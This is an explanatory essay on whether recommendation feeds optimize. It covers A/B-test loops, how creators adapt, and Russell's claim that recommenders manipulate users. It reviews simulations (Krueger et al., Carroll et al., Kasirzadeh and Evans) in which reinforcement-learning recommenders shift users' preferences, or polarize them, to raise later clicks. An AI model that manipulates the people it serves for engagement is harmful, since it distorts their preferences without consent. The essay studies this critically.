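Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning was still rare in the largest live recommenders. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still considered it hard to deploy, because it needs huge amounts of data and a reward that suits one page may not suit another. Wang's team has deployed a supervised alternative in Pinterest's home feed, search, related Pins and notifications. In X's published design, models predict immediate responses and engineers set the weights.

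Exceptions include REINFORCE, which was running in production at YouTube when Chen and colleagues described it, and OneRec, which was already serving part of Kuaishou's traffic in 2025. But Chen and colleagues don't give the exact reward or the share of recommendations that came from their model. Ie and colleagues limited the time horizon to "N days" without giving the number, and they describe a test, not a permanent launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of what people watch on YouTube today comes from a system that plans ahead, or how far ahead it plans.

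The published results probably also overstate how well these methods work, since company staff wrote nearly all of these papers and have little reason to publish failures. Wang and colleagues did report one. Pinterest had launched a penalty for Pins that people opened and abandoned within a second, and the home feed's overall metrics improved. But longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less often, so the team had to shorten the limit to half a second for those users.

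## How experiments and company metrics steer the system

Pinterest found its mistake with the one-second penalty only because the team kept measuring after the launch. The strongest case for calling feeds real optimizers rests on this kind of checking, and the optimizer in that case is the company, not the model. The ranking model only predicts the next response. But staff repeatedly change the model, the weights and the demotions, and they keep whatever improves the company's metrics. After thousands of rounds, the feed may serve long-term goals that were never part of the model's training.

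### From a proposal to a launch

Each round of the experiment loop starts with a proposed change. Suppose an engineer at a video app thinks people see too many similar clips, so she writes a stronger rule against repetition. The company gives the new feed to a random 1% of users while another random 1% keep the old one. Because the groups are random, any difference between them beyond ordinary noise should come from the change.

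After a week or two, the team compares the groups using its launch criteria. These typically include a main metric that the change should raise, such as viewing time, and guardrails, which are metrics it must not worsen, such as the number of reports. Cunningham says companies always treat these goals and guardrails as flexible, so a change that narrowly misses one may still launch. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2015 that they judged new algorithms by medium-term viewing and cancellation rates, because more viewing was strongly correlated with better retention.

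If the change passes, nearly everyone gets it. The company may keep a holdout group, a small random set of users who stay on the old system for months or years. For example, Twitter kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed after it introduced ranking in 2016. A holdout group shows whether gains last and measures the combined effect of many launches. For everyone else, the new feed becomes the baseline that the next proposal has to beat.

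### How retention can shape a short-sighted model

Cunningham's view that these companies value engagement mainly as a means to retention fits what they tell investors. Most publicly traded platforms report only one non-financial metric in their quarterly earnings, the number of active users, and Cunningham doesn't know of any that reports total engagement. Leaders would accept fewer active users now if they were confident of having more later. Outsiders can't easily check whether retention is the real goal, because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so they can rarely tell which of the two led a company to launch a change.

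If Cunningham is right, the loop can give a myopic model long-term effects. Let $c_n$ be the whole system after $n$ rounds, including its model, weights and rules, and let $c'$ be a proposed replacement. In a simplified version of the loop,

$$c_{n+1}=\begin{cases}c' & \text{if }\hat R(c')-\hat R(c_n)>\tau\\[2pt] c_n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat R$ is measured retention and $\tau$ is the margin a change has to clear. Imagine two ranking models that forecast likes equally well, one of which happens to favor close friends and brings back 0.2% more people. The training loss can't separate them. An A/B test can, and the company will keep the better one even if nobody knows why it works.

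A company following the same procedure would keep a change that brought people back by making them anxious about missing something. This could happen without anyone intending or noticing it, which is why the argument matters for AI risk.

However, a test can detect only effects that appear while it is running, and companies have reasons to keep tests short. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) explains that many short experiments are ideal for a company that judges its testing by the returns from the winning changes and loses something with each delay. Short tests are good at finding large, quick gains, but they miss slow recoveries like the one after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. In practice, $\hat R$ therefore often measures whether people came back within the next two weeks.

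Companies also care about test results other than retention. A comment makes the platform more valuable to the person who receives it, and this benefit can go unmeasured in a test that tracks only the commenter. Because of such network effects, according to Cunningham, companies are generally willing to give up a little measured retention for more engagement.

### YouTube changes its target

YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2012 is the best-known case of a company steering toward retention. Cunningham recounts that in 2010, Davidson and colleagues at YouTube listed the metrics they used to evaluate recommendations. These included click-through rate, session length, and a "long" click-through rate, which counted only clicks that led someone to watch a substantial part of the video. So YouTube could already distinguish a misleading thumbnail from a satisfying video two years before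 the switch. In a 2012 blog post, YouTube acknowledged that its old features had been "designed to drive views".

Clicks fell at first, so a team that used clicks to decide what to launch would have rejected the new ranking. The loop of experiments and launches can improve a metric but cannot show that the metric is wrong, so someone with enough authority had to judge that from other evidence.

YouTube then used its usual experiments to tune ranking toward the new target. In 2016, Covington and colleagues at YouTube wrote that the ranking objective was "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results" and was generally a simple function of expected watch time. Watch time was still a proxy, since a person can watch for an hour and regret it, but it was closer to what YouTube wanted than the old target.

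### X gives up some time for more posts

X accepted a much smaller loss in July 2026, when it began favoring posts by mutual follows. Original posts reportedly rose by 1.8% while time on the platform fell by 0.13%. Both figures are uncertain because Nikita Bier's announcement, quoted in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026), contains no test results. Bier wrote that data on mutual follows had been "missing from the algo", so people saw fewer of their friends in their replies. He also expected the change to help groups form around shared interests.

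If the figures are right, someone who usually spends half an hour a day on X spent about two seconds less. A company that cared only about time spent during the test would still have rejected the change. But more original posts give everyone else more to read, so X may have expected to recover the time later. The test may also have understated the benefit because of what statisticians call interference. If people in the test group post more, their friends in the control group see those posts too and may stay longer, which narrows the measured difference between the groups.

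X's managers may instead have wanted a friendlier site for its own sake. A single launch isn't enough to tell whether a company is patiently pursuing retention or acting on a preference about what its product should be like.

The change noticeably altered some feeds. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) reports that in April, accounts the blogger follows supplied 27% of the posts in the blogger's feed. After the change, they supplied 37% of the first 300 posts. This is one account, and X could have made other changes in between. Some users who follow thousands of accounts complained that they now saw almost nothing but posts from mutuals.

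Bier's explanation also suggests that the loop doesn't search thoroughly for improvements. Whether two people follow each other is one of the most obvious facts a social network has about them. X may have lost this signal when it removed its hand-made features, but a thorough search should have restored it quickly.

### How much the launches add up to

Platforms rarely reveal how many ranking tests they run, but the number of users sets a rough limit. If every test needs its own 1% of users for two weeks, a company has room for 2,600 tests a year, and it can fit in more by letting them overlap. Suppose it runs 2,000 and launches one in ten, and that each launch had a measured gain of 0.1% in viewing time. Such a gain would be typical of the live results at Kuaishou and Pinterest described earlier. If all 200 gains were real and compounded fully, the total would be

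$$1.001^{200}\approx 1.22$$

or 22% more viewing time than without that year's launches. The real total is probably much lower.

Some changes that win their experiments have no real effect. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) cites an estimate that false positives can make up as much as 25% of significant results when companies don't correct for running many tests. In the paper's own simulations, the share reached 50% when 80% of the proposals had no effect. For example, if 800 of 1,000 proposals have no effect, a 5% error rate lets 40 of them through by chance. If the tests detect only a fifth of the 200 real improvements, that adds another 40 winners, so half of the launched changes have no effect.

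The measured gains of launched changes are also too high on average, even when the improvement is real. This is the winner's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines as the gap between a launched change's estimated effect and its true effect. In a hypothetical experiment with 10 million people in each group, where the standard deviation of viewing time equals its average, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045%, and a measured gain must be at least 0.088% to pass the usual significance test. A change with a true effect of 0.03% can pass only if random error inflates its measured gain. The changes of this size that pass have an average measured gain of about 0.11%, more than three times the true effect. For changes with a true effect of 0.1%, the average measured gain among those that pass is about 0.13%.

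Companies can reduce the error by shrinking the estimates, which means pulling unusually large ones toward a more typical value. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proposes one method. Companies can also repeat a test before trusting its result, though that leaves less room for other tests.

If half of the 200 launches did nothing and the other half had true effects of 0.075%, the total would be about 8%, not 22%. Overlap between launches reduces the total further. For example, two teams may each find a way to make the feed less repetitive, and the two changes may add 0.1% each on their own but only 0.12% together. Some gains also fade when a feature stops being new, and others turn into losses, as in Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality adjustments.

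One comparison suggests that the lasting gains are smaller still. According to Cunningham's summary of the 2020 experiment, Facebook users who were switched to a chronological feed spent 20% less time on the platform over three months. This means people spent about 25% more time with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. If ten years of ranking work produced that advantage, the average gain was a little over 2% a year. The true figure may be higher, because the effect was probably still growing when the experiment ended, and because the chronological group still saw posts by people who had learned to write for a ranked feed.

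### What creators learn

Creators' learning creates a second feedback loop. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Ranking rewards some messages, creators see which ones spread, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. The company's A/B tests tend to miss this change, as they miss other effects shared across test groups. Even a holdout group sees posts that creators made with the new ranking in mind.

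A simple model shows how a modest advantage can build up. Let $p$ be the share of posts that are provocative, and suppose these posts get 20% more reach than others. If creators shift their effort in proportion to reach, the share after one round is

$$p'=\frac{1.2\,p}{1+0.2\,p}$$

This multiplies the ratio of provocative posts to others by 1.2 each round. The share of provocative posts rises from 10% to 50% after twelve rounds, even though nobody at the company wanted more provocation and no creator planned the overall result.

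Not all real creators respond, however. *Producer Engagement* describes an experiment that gave some people on a social platform more engagement than they would otherwise have received. Most didn't significantly change their behavior, but some spent substantially more time on the platform, posted more and interacted more with other people's posts. If one creator in ten adjusted in the model above and everyone posted equally often, the share of provocative posts would reach only 14%. But the experiment suggests that the people who respond also post more, so they would influence the feed out of proportion to their number.

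Cunningham describes a model in which this kind of selection favors false headlines. Honest publishers choose the most attractive headline that is true, while dishonest ones choose from all possible headlines. A true headline gives the reader a benefit $s$, which depends on how intriguing it is, and a false one gives nothing. Readers learn to be skeptical, and dishonest publishers move toward whatever still gets the most clicks. They keep moving until all the headlines they use offer readers the same expected benefit $\kappa$. It follows that the share of headlines that are false is

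$$1-\frac{\kappa}{s}\qquad\text{for } s>\kappa$$

and zero for duller ones. A headline slightly above the threshold, at $1.25\kappa$, is false 20% of the time, and one at $2\kappa$ is false half the time. Readers' skepticism limits the reward for lying but doesn't remove it, because an intriguing headline might always be true. In this model, readers would be better off, and more likely to return, if the platform ranked by quality as well as engagement.

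Creators learn more clumsily in practice than in such models. In January 2026, people on X were advising each other to answer every comment because an author's reply supposedly counted 75 times as much as a like. thezvi thought this advice reflected only the old system. Posters also mention *New York Times* reporting without linking to it, because they expect a link to reduce their reach. Bier says X fixed its penalty on links in 2025, but many users don't believe him. Other lessons are probably correct. thezvi reports that going viral has always required being "at least a little bit toxic", since people reply when a post leaves them something to correct.

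The creators' loop can also hurt the company. Cunningham thinks Facebook drove many good creators to Instagram, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, especially by letting copied material spread. Facebook's payments to attract creators often backfired. A short test of a feed that favored copied posts could easily have shown a gain, because the creators would not yet have left.

### How strong a process run by people can be

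Skeptics can accept everything above and still deny that the company and its creators together make a strong optimizer. Both loops are slow and noisy, the people who run them want different things, and outsiders can interfere. Experiments also normally change the system in small steps, and each step has to look better by itself. A plan that worsens the metrics for six months before improving them will fail its first test unless a manager overrides the result.

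The slowness may be temporary. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that run much of the loop on "the world's largest video delivery platform", presumably YouTube. An offline agent screens ideas using quick-to-compute proxy metrics, and a slower online agent tests those that pass against delayed business metrics. The agents raised the number of experiments by an order of magnitude, while engineers shifted toward setting limits and long-term goals. *AgentX* (2026) describes another production system that proposes changes, writes the code, evaluates the results and uses records of its earlier attempts to improve its own agents.

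Automation doesn't create more users to test on, though, or let a company measure next month's retention today. Most of the extra experiments therefore have to rely on offline proxies, and any flaw in those proxies affects which ideas reach real users. If ten times as many useless ideas enter live tests and the significance threshold stays the same, about ten times as many will pass by chance.

The agents' ideas have been fairly conventional so far. *AutoRSE* (2026) gave agents faithful copies of leading recommendation algorithms, with one graphics processor and twelve hours to improve each. The agents improved them mostly through engineering refinements rather than new ideas. Agents like these would speed up the existing search for improvements without greatly broadening the range of ideas tried.

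Disagreement among staff about the company's aims also weakens the process. According to Cunningham, engineers often argue that people reveal what they want through engagement and that judging quality is paternalistic, while other staff try to reduce offensive material. This disagreement affects how companies design surveys. They often try several wordings of a question and keep the one whose answers best match their internal ratings of quality and sensitivity, which leads to odd questions such as "is this good for the world?" The resulting survey appears to measure users' preferences but partly reflects what staff already wanted to demote. As a result, the company optimizes retention less consistently, and people who care about other things can influence the feed.

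Outside pressure can change the target too, but not always for the better. In 2016, critics attacked Facebook for using human judgment to decide which topics were "trending". Facebook responded by replacing many projects that involved human judgment with automatic systems.

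## Whether a one-step predictor can learn to change its users

A company's experiments can lead it to choose a feed that changes people, even if nobody intended to change them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that the algorithm itself learns to do this. He argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does better by making people's preferences more predictable than by just showing them what they already like. The more predictable people are, the easier it is to find things they will click on. Russell says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making people more extreme. He writes that it learns to modify the user's mind "like any rational entity" would modify its environment, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

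If Russell is right, feeds already reach a goal by an indirect route that nobody chose, which is one thing that makes strong optimizers dangerous. His argument assumes that the system is rewarded for clicks that come after a person has changed, that it can find sequences of posts that change people, and that the changed people click more.

### The premises and the one-step model

An ordinary ranking model gets no reward for later clicks, because its loss covers only the immediate response to each post. Systems with longer horizons, such as YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, get some reward for activity over the following hours, but changing someone's politics probably takes much longer.

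A one-step model also can't search for sequences of posts. Suppose a post has a 2% chance of a click, but seeing it would make a person one percentage point more likely to click on each of the next 1,000 posts. Showing it would gain about ten clicks, but a one-step ranker would still put it below any post with a 3% chance of a click.

The premise that users click more after a recommender changes them is plausible. A user might click on 5% of left-wing posts and 5% of right-wing posts. If she becomes a partisan who clicks on 9% of one side's posts and 1% of the other's, her average click rate across the two sides is still 5%, but a feed that shows her only her own side's posts gets nearly twice as many clicks as before.

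However, a system can make people more predictable without getting more clicks from them. The average log loss is at least 0.199 for a post with a 5% chance of a click and at least 0.303 for one with a 9% chance, but it can be zero for someone who never clicks. If a system could change people to reduce its prediction loss, it would do best by boring them until they stopped clicking. Russell's argument therefore requires a system that is rewarded for clicks, but ranking models are usually trained for accuracy.

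Russell has since been more cautious about the evidence. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that we don't know whether algorithms are destroying society, because the facts are hidden inside the companies. He repeated that algorithms have learned to manipulate people, but added "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built".

### A request for evidence

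zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether anything supported Russell's claim. zdgroff, whose name is Zach Freitas-Groff, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that current ones did. Making people more predictable seemed hard, and any gain from it would be swamped by noise and by the gain from showing people what they already wanted.

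The commenter reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and this may make them more extreme in a self-reinforcing cycle. The commenter had seen nothing that favored Russell's explanation over this one. Another commenter, nora, replied that the pressure Russell described would be strong if people's preferences were malleable and algorithms were good enough to detect that. Nora thought both were likely.

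SamClarke questioned whether it mattered if the algorithm radicalized people "intentionally". If changing users is a good way to minimize the loss, training will select a model that does it, however we describe the model's goals. For a one-step model, though, the records are fixed during training, so changing users can't reduce the loss. reallyeli responded by asking whether training would select a different model if extreme content didn't make people more predictable, and guessed that it wouldn't, because extreme content also gets clicks immediately. This question is useful because it tests whether training favors extreme content for its effect on users or for its immediate clicks, without needing a definition of intention.

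Ozzie Gooen pointed to anecdotes about people who had become more extreme after watching or reading the news, and argued that if news channels change preferences, recommenders that send people to those channels do too. zdgroff answered that such changes probably take prolonged exposure. An algorithm would have to recommend many videos to change someone's preferences, and the clicks on those videos should affect its reward far more than any later change in behavior. Gooen agreed that this account was fairly different from Russell's.

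Flodorner offered the most concrete lead, noting that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. Such a system could have an incentive to change users' preferences, depending on what information it used. But Facebook's paper gave few details about the experiments, and Flodorner couldn't tell whether a short-sighted method would have worked as well. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that a feed was changing people to get more clicks later.

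### Side effects, selection and pursuit

It helps to separate three ways in which a feed could change people:

- **Side effect:** the system shows people what they will click on now, and this happens to change them.
- **Selection:** retraining or A/B tests favor versions of the system that change people, because the changes improve a metric.
- **Pursuit:** the system chooses items because the resulting change will bring more reward later.

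Russell describes pursuit, while reallyeli's simpler explanation is a side effect.

A one-step predictor can easily change people as a side effect, and shortening a system's horizon removes only some of the incentives to influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would become a believer if he saw them. The system loses 100 points by showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. Converting Bob therefore yields a net gain only from the third step onward, so a system that looks one step ahead doesn't do it. But if Bob is already a believer, the same system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and he remains a believer. With clickbait, a short horizon is worse than a long one because a one-step system ignores the trust it destroys.

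It is uncertain how often side effects like these occur. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for filter bubbles and rabbit holes as mixed.

Selection is harder to analyze, and repeated retraining is less able to produce it than one might expect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys the mathematics of models that influence what they predict. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the behavior of users when model $\theta$ runs the feed. A stable model $\theta_{PS}$ is one that retraining on its own users leaves unchanged, while an optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ has the lowest loss once we count its effect on users:

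$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}\big(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})\big),\qquad \theta_{PO}=\arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}\big(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)\big)$$

If retraining converges, it reaches a stable model. A system that deliberately made its users predictable would aim for the optimal model instead. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that the two models are close under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can also be far apart.

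Suppose a feed shows more political posts when it forecasts more clicks on them, and people come to like what they see. A forecast of $\theta$ then leads to a true click rate of, say, $0.1+0.8\theta$. If the first forecast is 20%, the observed rate is 26%, so retraining raises the forecast to 26%. The next rate is about 31%, and the process eventually settles at 50%. With squared-error loss, the average loss for a forecast of $\theta$ is

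$$0.1+0.6\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

This is 0.25 at a forecast of 50%, the worst possible value, and only 0.10 at a forecast of zero or 100%. Retraining has changed these people a great deal, but it has made them as hard to predict as possible. With a different response curve, retraining could push them to an extreme instead. Either way, each round only fits the model to the latest behavior, without comparing how predictable people would become under different models.

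### How an outer loop can reward changing people

A second layer of training can make that comparison. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they receive later. In their terms, the incentive to do so is hidden if training doesn't lead the learner to act on it. They asked whether changing the training method, but not the performance measure, could reveal a hidden incentive.

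Their inner loop trained each learner in an ordinary, myopic way. The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changed settings such as the learning rate.

One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

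| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, averaging −0.5, even though constant cooperation would average zero. Learners trained without the outer loop almost always defected, as intended, but those trained with the outer loop and a large population often cooperated.

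The inner training still rewarded only the current round. But some learners happened to cooperate more than others and did better in later rounds as a result, so the outer loop was more likely to copy them. Larger populations strengthened the effect by producing more of these outliers, and shorter intervals gave the outer loop more chances to copy them.

Another test used pure prediction, which is closer to what a ranking model does. The learner had to forecast two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. Ordinary training produced the best forecasts. With the outer loop, learners often made a worse forecast that made the next round easier to predict.

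Krueger and colleagues also found that a learner can behave non-myopically without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a simple reinforcement learner trained only on the current reward kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came right after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. As a result, its estimate of the value of cooperating wrongly included the benefit of the previous move. A ranking model that takes a person's recent history as input should be less prone to this error, because the history helps separate the effect of earlier posts from that of the current one.

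They then built a toy news recommender in which a small neural network predicted which type of article a user would click on. In the simulation, showing an article always increases that type of user's interest in its topic, and users become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them. The outer loop compared 20 networks by accuracy every ten steps. Networks trained this way became accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among networks with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulated users, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop can increase it.

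As a remedy, the researchers tried context swapping, which rotates learners among several copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices reward now to improve its environment, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to favor the one that made the sacrifice. Context swapping reduced the problem to near its original level in most versions of the two simple tests, but it didn't work well in the toy recommender.

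A company's A/B tests resemble the outer loop. Each version of the feed usually keeps the same users throughout a test, so its results reflect any change it causes in them. Moving users to a different version every day would work somewhat like context swapping, but it would also hide delayed benefits, such as the gains from demoting clickbait. Selection for changing users is probably weak, because tastes may take longer to change than a typical test lasts. The simulations show that such selection is possible, but not whether it has happened at any company.

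### Recommenders that plan ahead, with simulated users

Other simulations reward the recommender for later engagement, so it can learn to change users in ways that increase that engagement. In a 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll, Russell and colleagues compared a one-step recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning. They scored the chosen items separately by the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed.

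| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement by shifting users toward one narrow set of preferences. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The one-step recommender also shifted users in this direction, but much less strongly, and that shift is a side effect in the sense used above.

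The penalized version was also rewarded for items that would have suited the user's initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. This prevented the worst shifts, but engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the one-step recommender. A company would probably find that expensive. A model trained on past interactions could also predict many of these shifts in advance, so a platform could in principle check a recommender before launching it.

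All this depends on how the simulated users work. Their preferences are directions on a circle, and all start near the same point. Users choose items that match their preferences, with some randomness, and gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues made choices less random near certain points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences there. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property.

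Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a test, independent of intentions, for whether a recommender pursues changes in its users' preferences. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences. This is a more formal version of reallyeli's question.

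Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has five kinds of users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from each of the other two sources. The crucial assumption is that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on studies of polarization but greatly simplified it. They also capped the chance of a click at 75%.

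They trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to make 30 recommendations to each user. For left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of these to learn what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed could change them.

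A one-step predictor that had learned these click rates would instead give the strongly left-wing user a left-wing article every time, since a 40% chance of a click beats a 10% chance. The manipulation appears only because the algorithm gets credit for later clicks.

The manipulation also earned little extra reward. A simple rule that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with the most successful one did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on manipulation even though a mostly harmless policy would have earned similar rewards. But the small difference also suggests that the advantage of manipulation could be hard to detect among real users, since the simulation was designed to make manipulation possible. Its users' politics shift within 30 articles, and nothing else influences them.

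### What live systems have shown

No one appears to have published a demonstration of pursuit in a live feed as of late 2026. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The lack of a published demonstration is only weak evidence that pursuit doesn't happen, because outsiders lack the data and companies have little reason to publish such a finding.

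A company could test directly whether its recommender has learned to change users. reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item people are likely to click and one they are less likely to click but that polarizes those who do. If a system trained on later clicks preferred the polarizing item, and stopped preferring it when training no longer gave credit for those clicks, that would be good evidence that it had learned to polarize users to get them.

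Some companies aim to change people's habits, but their staff chose that goal. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work at Spotify that adds a "stickiness" model to an existing predictor of brief engagement. The new model predicts how strong a listening habit someone will form with an item, because the designers believed such habits contribute to long-term satisfaction. The system can therefore favor an item for its effect on later behavior, which is close to pursuing a change in users, but it didn't learn on its own that changing them would improve its results.

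The closest thing to live evidence is an experiment on a large short-video platform, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). In a campaign meant to get people to bed, the platform boosted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest between 1 and 5 a.m. Among the people in the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

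Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data from which to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed them more. On this account, these users already liked celebrity content. It is hard to rule out that the videos also created some of that taste, but either way, staff chose the videos and the algorithm only learned from the response.

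The result also counts somewhat against this recommender having been good at manipulating users. For some users, the system apparently hadn't learned to predict that they enjoy celebrity videos until a campaign against late-night viewing supplied the data, and that should be much easier to learn than which sequence of posts would change what they want.

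## How to measure a feed's optimization power

A recommender that misses someone's taste for celebrity videos may still have picked every video it shows her from a pool of millions. By one common measure, that alone makes it a powerful optimizer. The measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an early and influential essay among writers on AI risk. It requires an order of preference over the possible outcomes and some way of counting them:

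$$\text{bits}=-\log_2\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one reached}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}$$

An outcome in the best half scores one bit and an outcome in the best quarter scores two. Each further bit halves the chance that a random pick would do as well.

Suppose a platform has 100 million recent posts and shows someone the 30 with the highest scores. A random post has a 30 in 100 million chance of being among them, so each slot in the feed represents about 21.7 bits of selection. If retrieval has already cut the pool to 1,500 posts, ranking accounts for 5.6 of those bits. The other 16 come from retrieval, provided it kept the 30 highest-scoring posts.

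### What the bits leave out

If the servers gave every post a random score and showed the 30 highest, each slot would still be worth 21.7 bits by that score. The calculation measures how rare a choice is under a given ordering, here the feed's own predictions, so a feed could be extremely selective even if its predictions of what people will do are wrong.

The calculation also measures selection among posts, while arguments about AI risk are about states of the world. If a person opens an app on 80% of days regardless of what it shows her, her return tomorrow counts as only 0.32 bits of optimization, even if the feed picked each of today's posts from 100 million.

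*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) distinguishes actions from outcomes and compares the outcome with a default, such as what would happen if the system did nothing. For a feed, a chronological list of posts from the accounts a person follows is a more realistic default than a random post, because hardly anyone would use an app that showed random posts. If those accounts wrote 1,500 of the 100 million posts, that person did about 16 bits of the selection by choosing whom to follow.

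Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that the figure depends mostly on the size of the option space and ignores how many attempts the search took. A platform that doubled its number of posts by admitting spam would gain one bit per slot without improving anyone's feed. In a later forum thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic said the measure had little practical use. Another participant replied that it implicitly accounts for resources such as computing time, since a system that wastes them achieves less. That reply works for a system judged by its results in the world, but not for a feed judged by how many posts it rejected.

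Bits are also hard to compare between different kinds of choice. A company that launches the best tenth of its proposed changes gets 3.3 bits per launch. That is far less than the feed gets per slot, yet one launch can alter a billion people's feeds. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

### From selection to value

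To estimate what the selection achieves, we need to know how closely the score tracks the thing someone wants. Let $S$ be a post's score and $V$ its true value, both in standard deviations from the average. The value could be the post's effect on retention, if we are judging the feed from the company's side, or the user's considered satisfaction. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

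$$V=rS+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the score. A post with score $s$ therefore has an expected value of $rs$. If the feed picks the highest score among $n$ candidates, the expected gain over a random pick is

$$E[V_{\text{chosen}}]=r\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates | Bits for the top pick | $m_n$ | Gain if $r=0.3$ | Gain if $r=0.6$ |
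|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 |
| 100,000,000 | 26.6 | 5.71 | 1.71 | 3.42 |

With a correlation of 0.3, expanding the pool from a thousand candidates to a million raises the gain only from 0.97 to 1.46. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain at any pool size. To double its gain just by adding candidates, a company with 1,000 would need more than ten billion.

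The gain grows so slowly because the tail of a normal distribution is thin. For large pools, $m_n$ is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the gain rises with the square root of the number of bits. The same holds for a whole page. At a correlation of 0.3, the best 30 posts of 1,500 have an average gain of 0.73, and the best 30 of 100 million have an average gain of 1.55. The larger pool gives slightly more than twice the gain for nearly four times as many bits per slot.

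Better signals can therefore help more than a bigger search. In the earlier clickbait example, which used invented numbers, engagement had a correlation of 0.3 with retention and quality had a correlation of 0.1. Combining the two in the best proportions raises the correlation with retention from 0.30 to 0.36. With 1,000 candidates, this increases the gain from 0.97 to 1.17. A feed ranked by engagement alone would need about 11,000 candidates to match that.

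A gain that is large in standard deviations can be tiny in absolute terms. If posts' effects on a user's chance of returning typically differ by only 0.01 percentage points, the best pick from 100 million raises that chance by less than 0.02 percentage points.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The factor $r$ is the mildest case of Goodhart's law, best known in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and all four occur in feeds.

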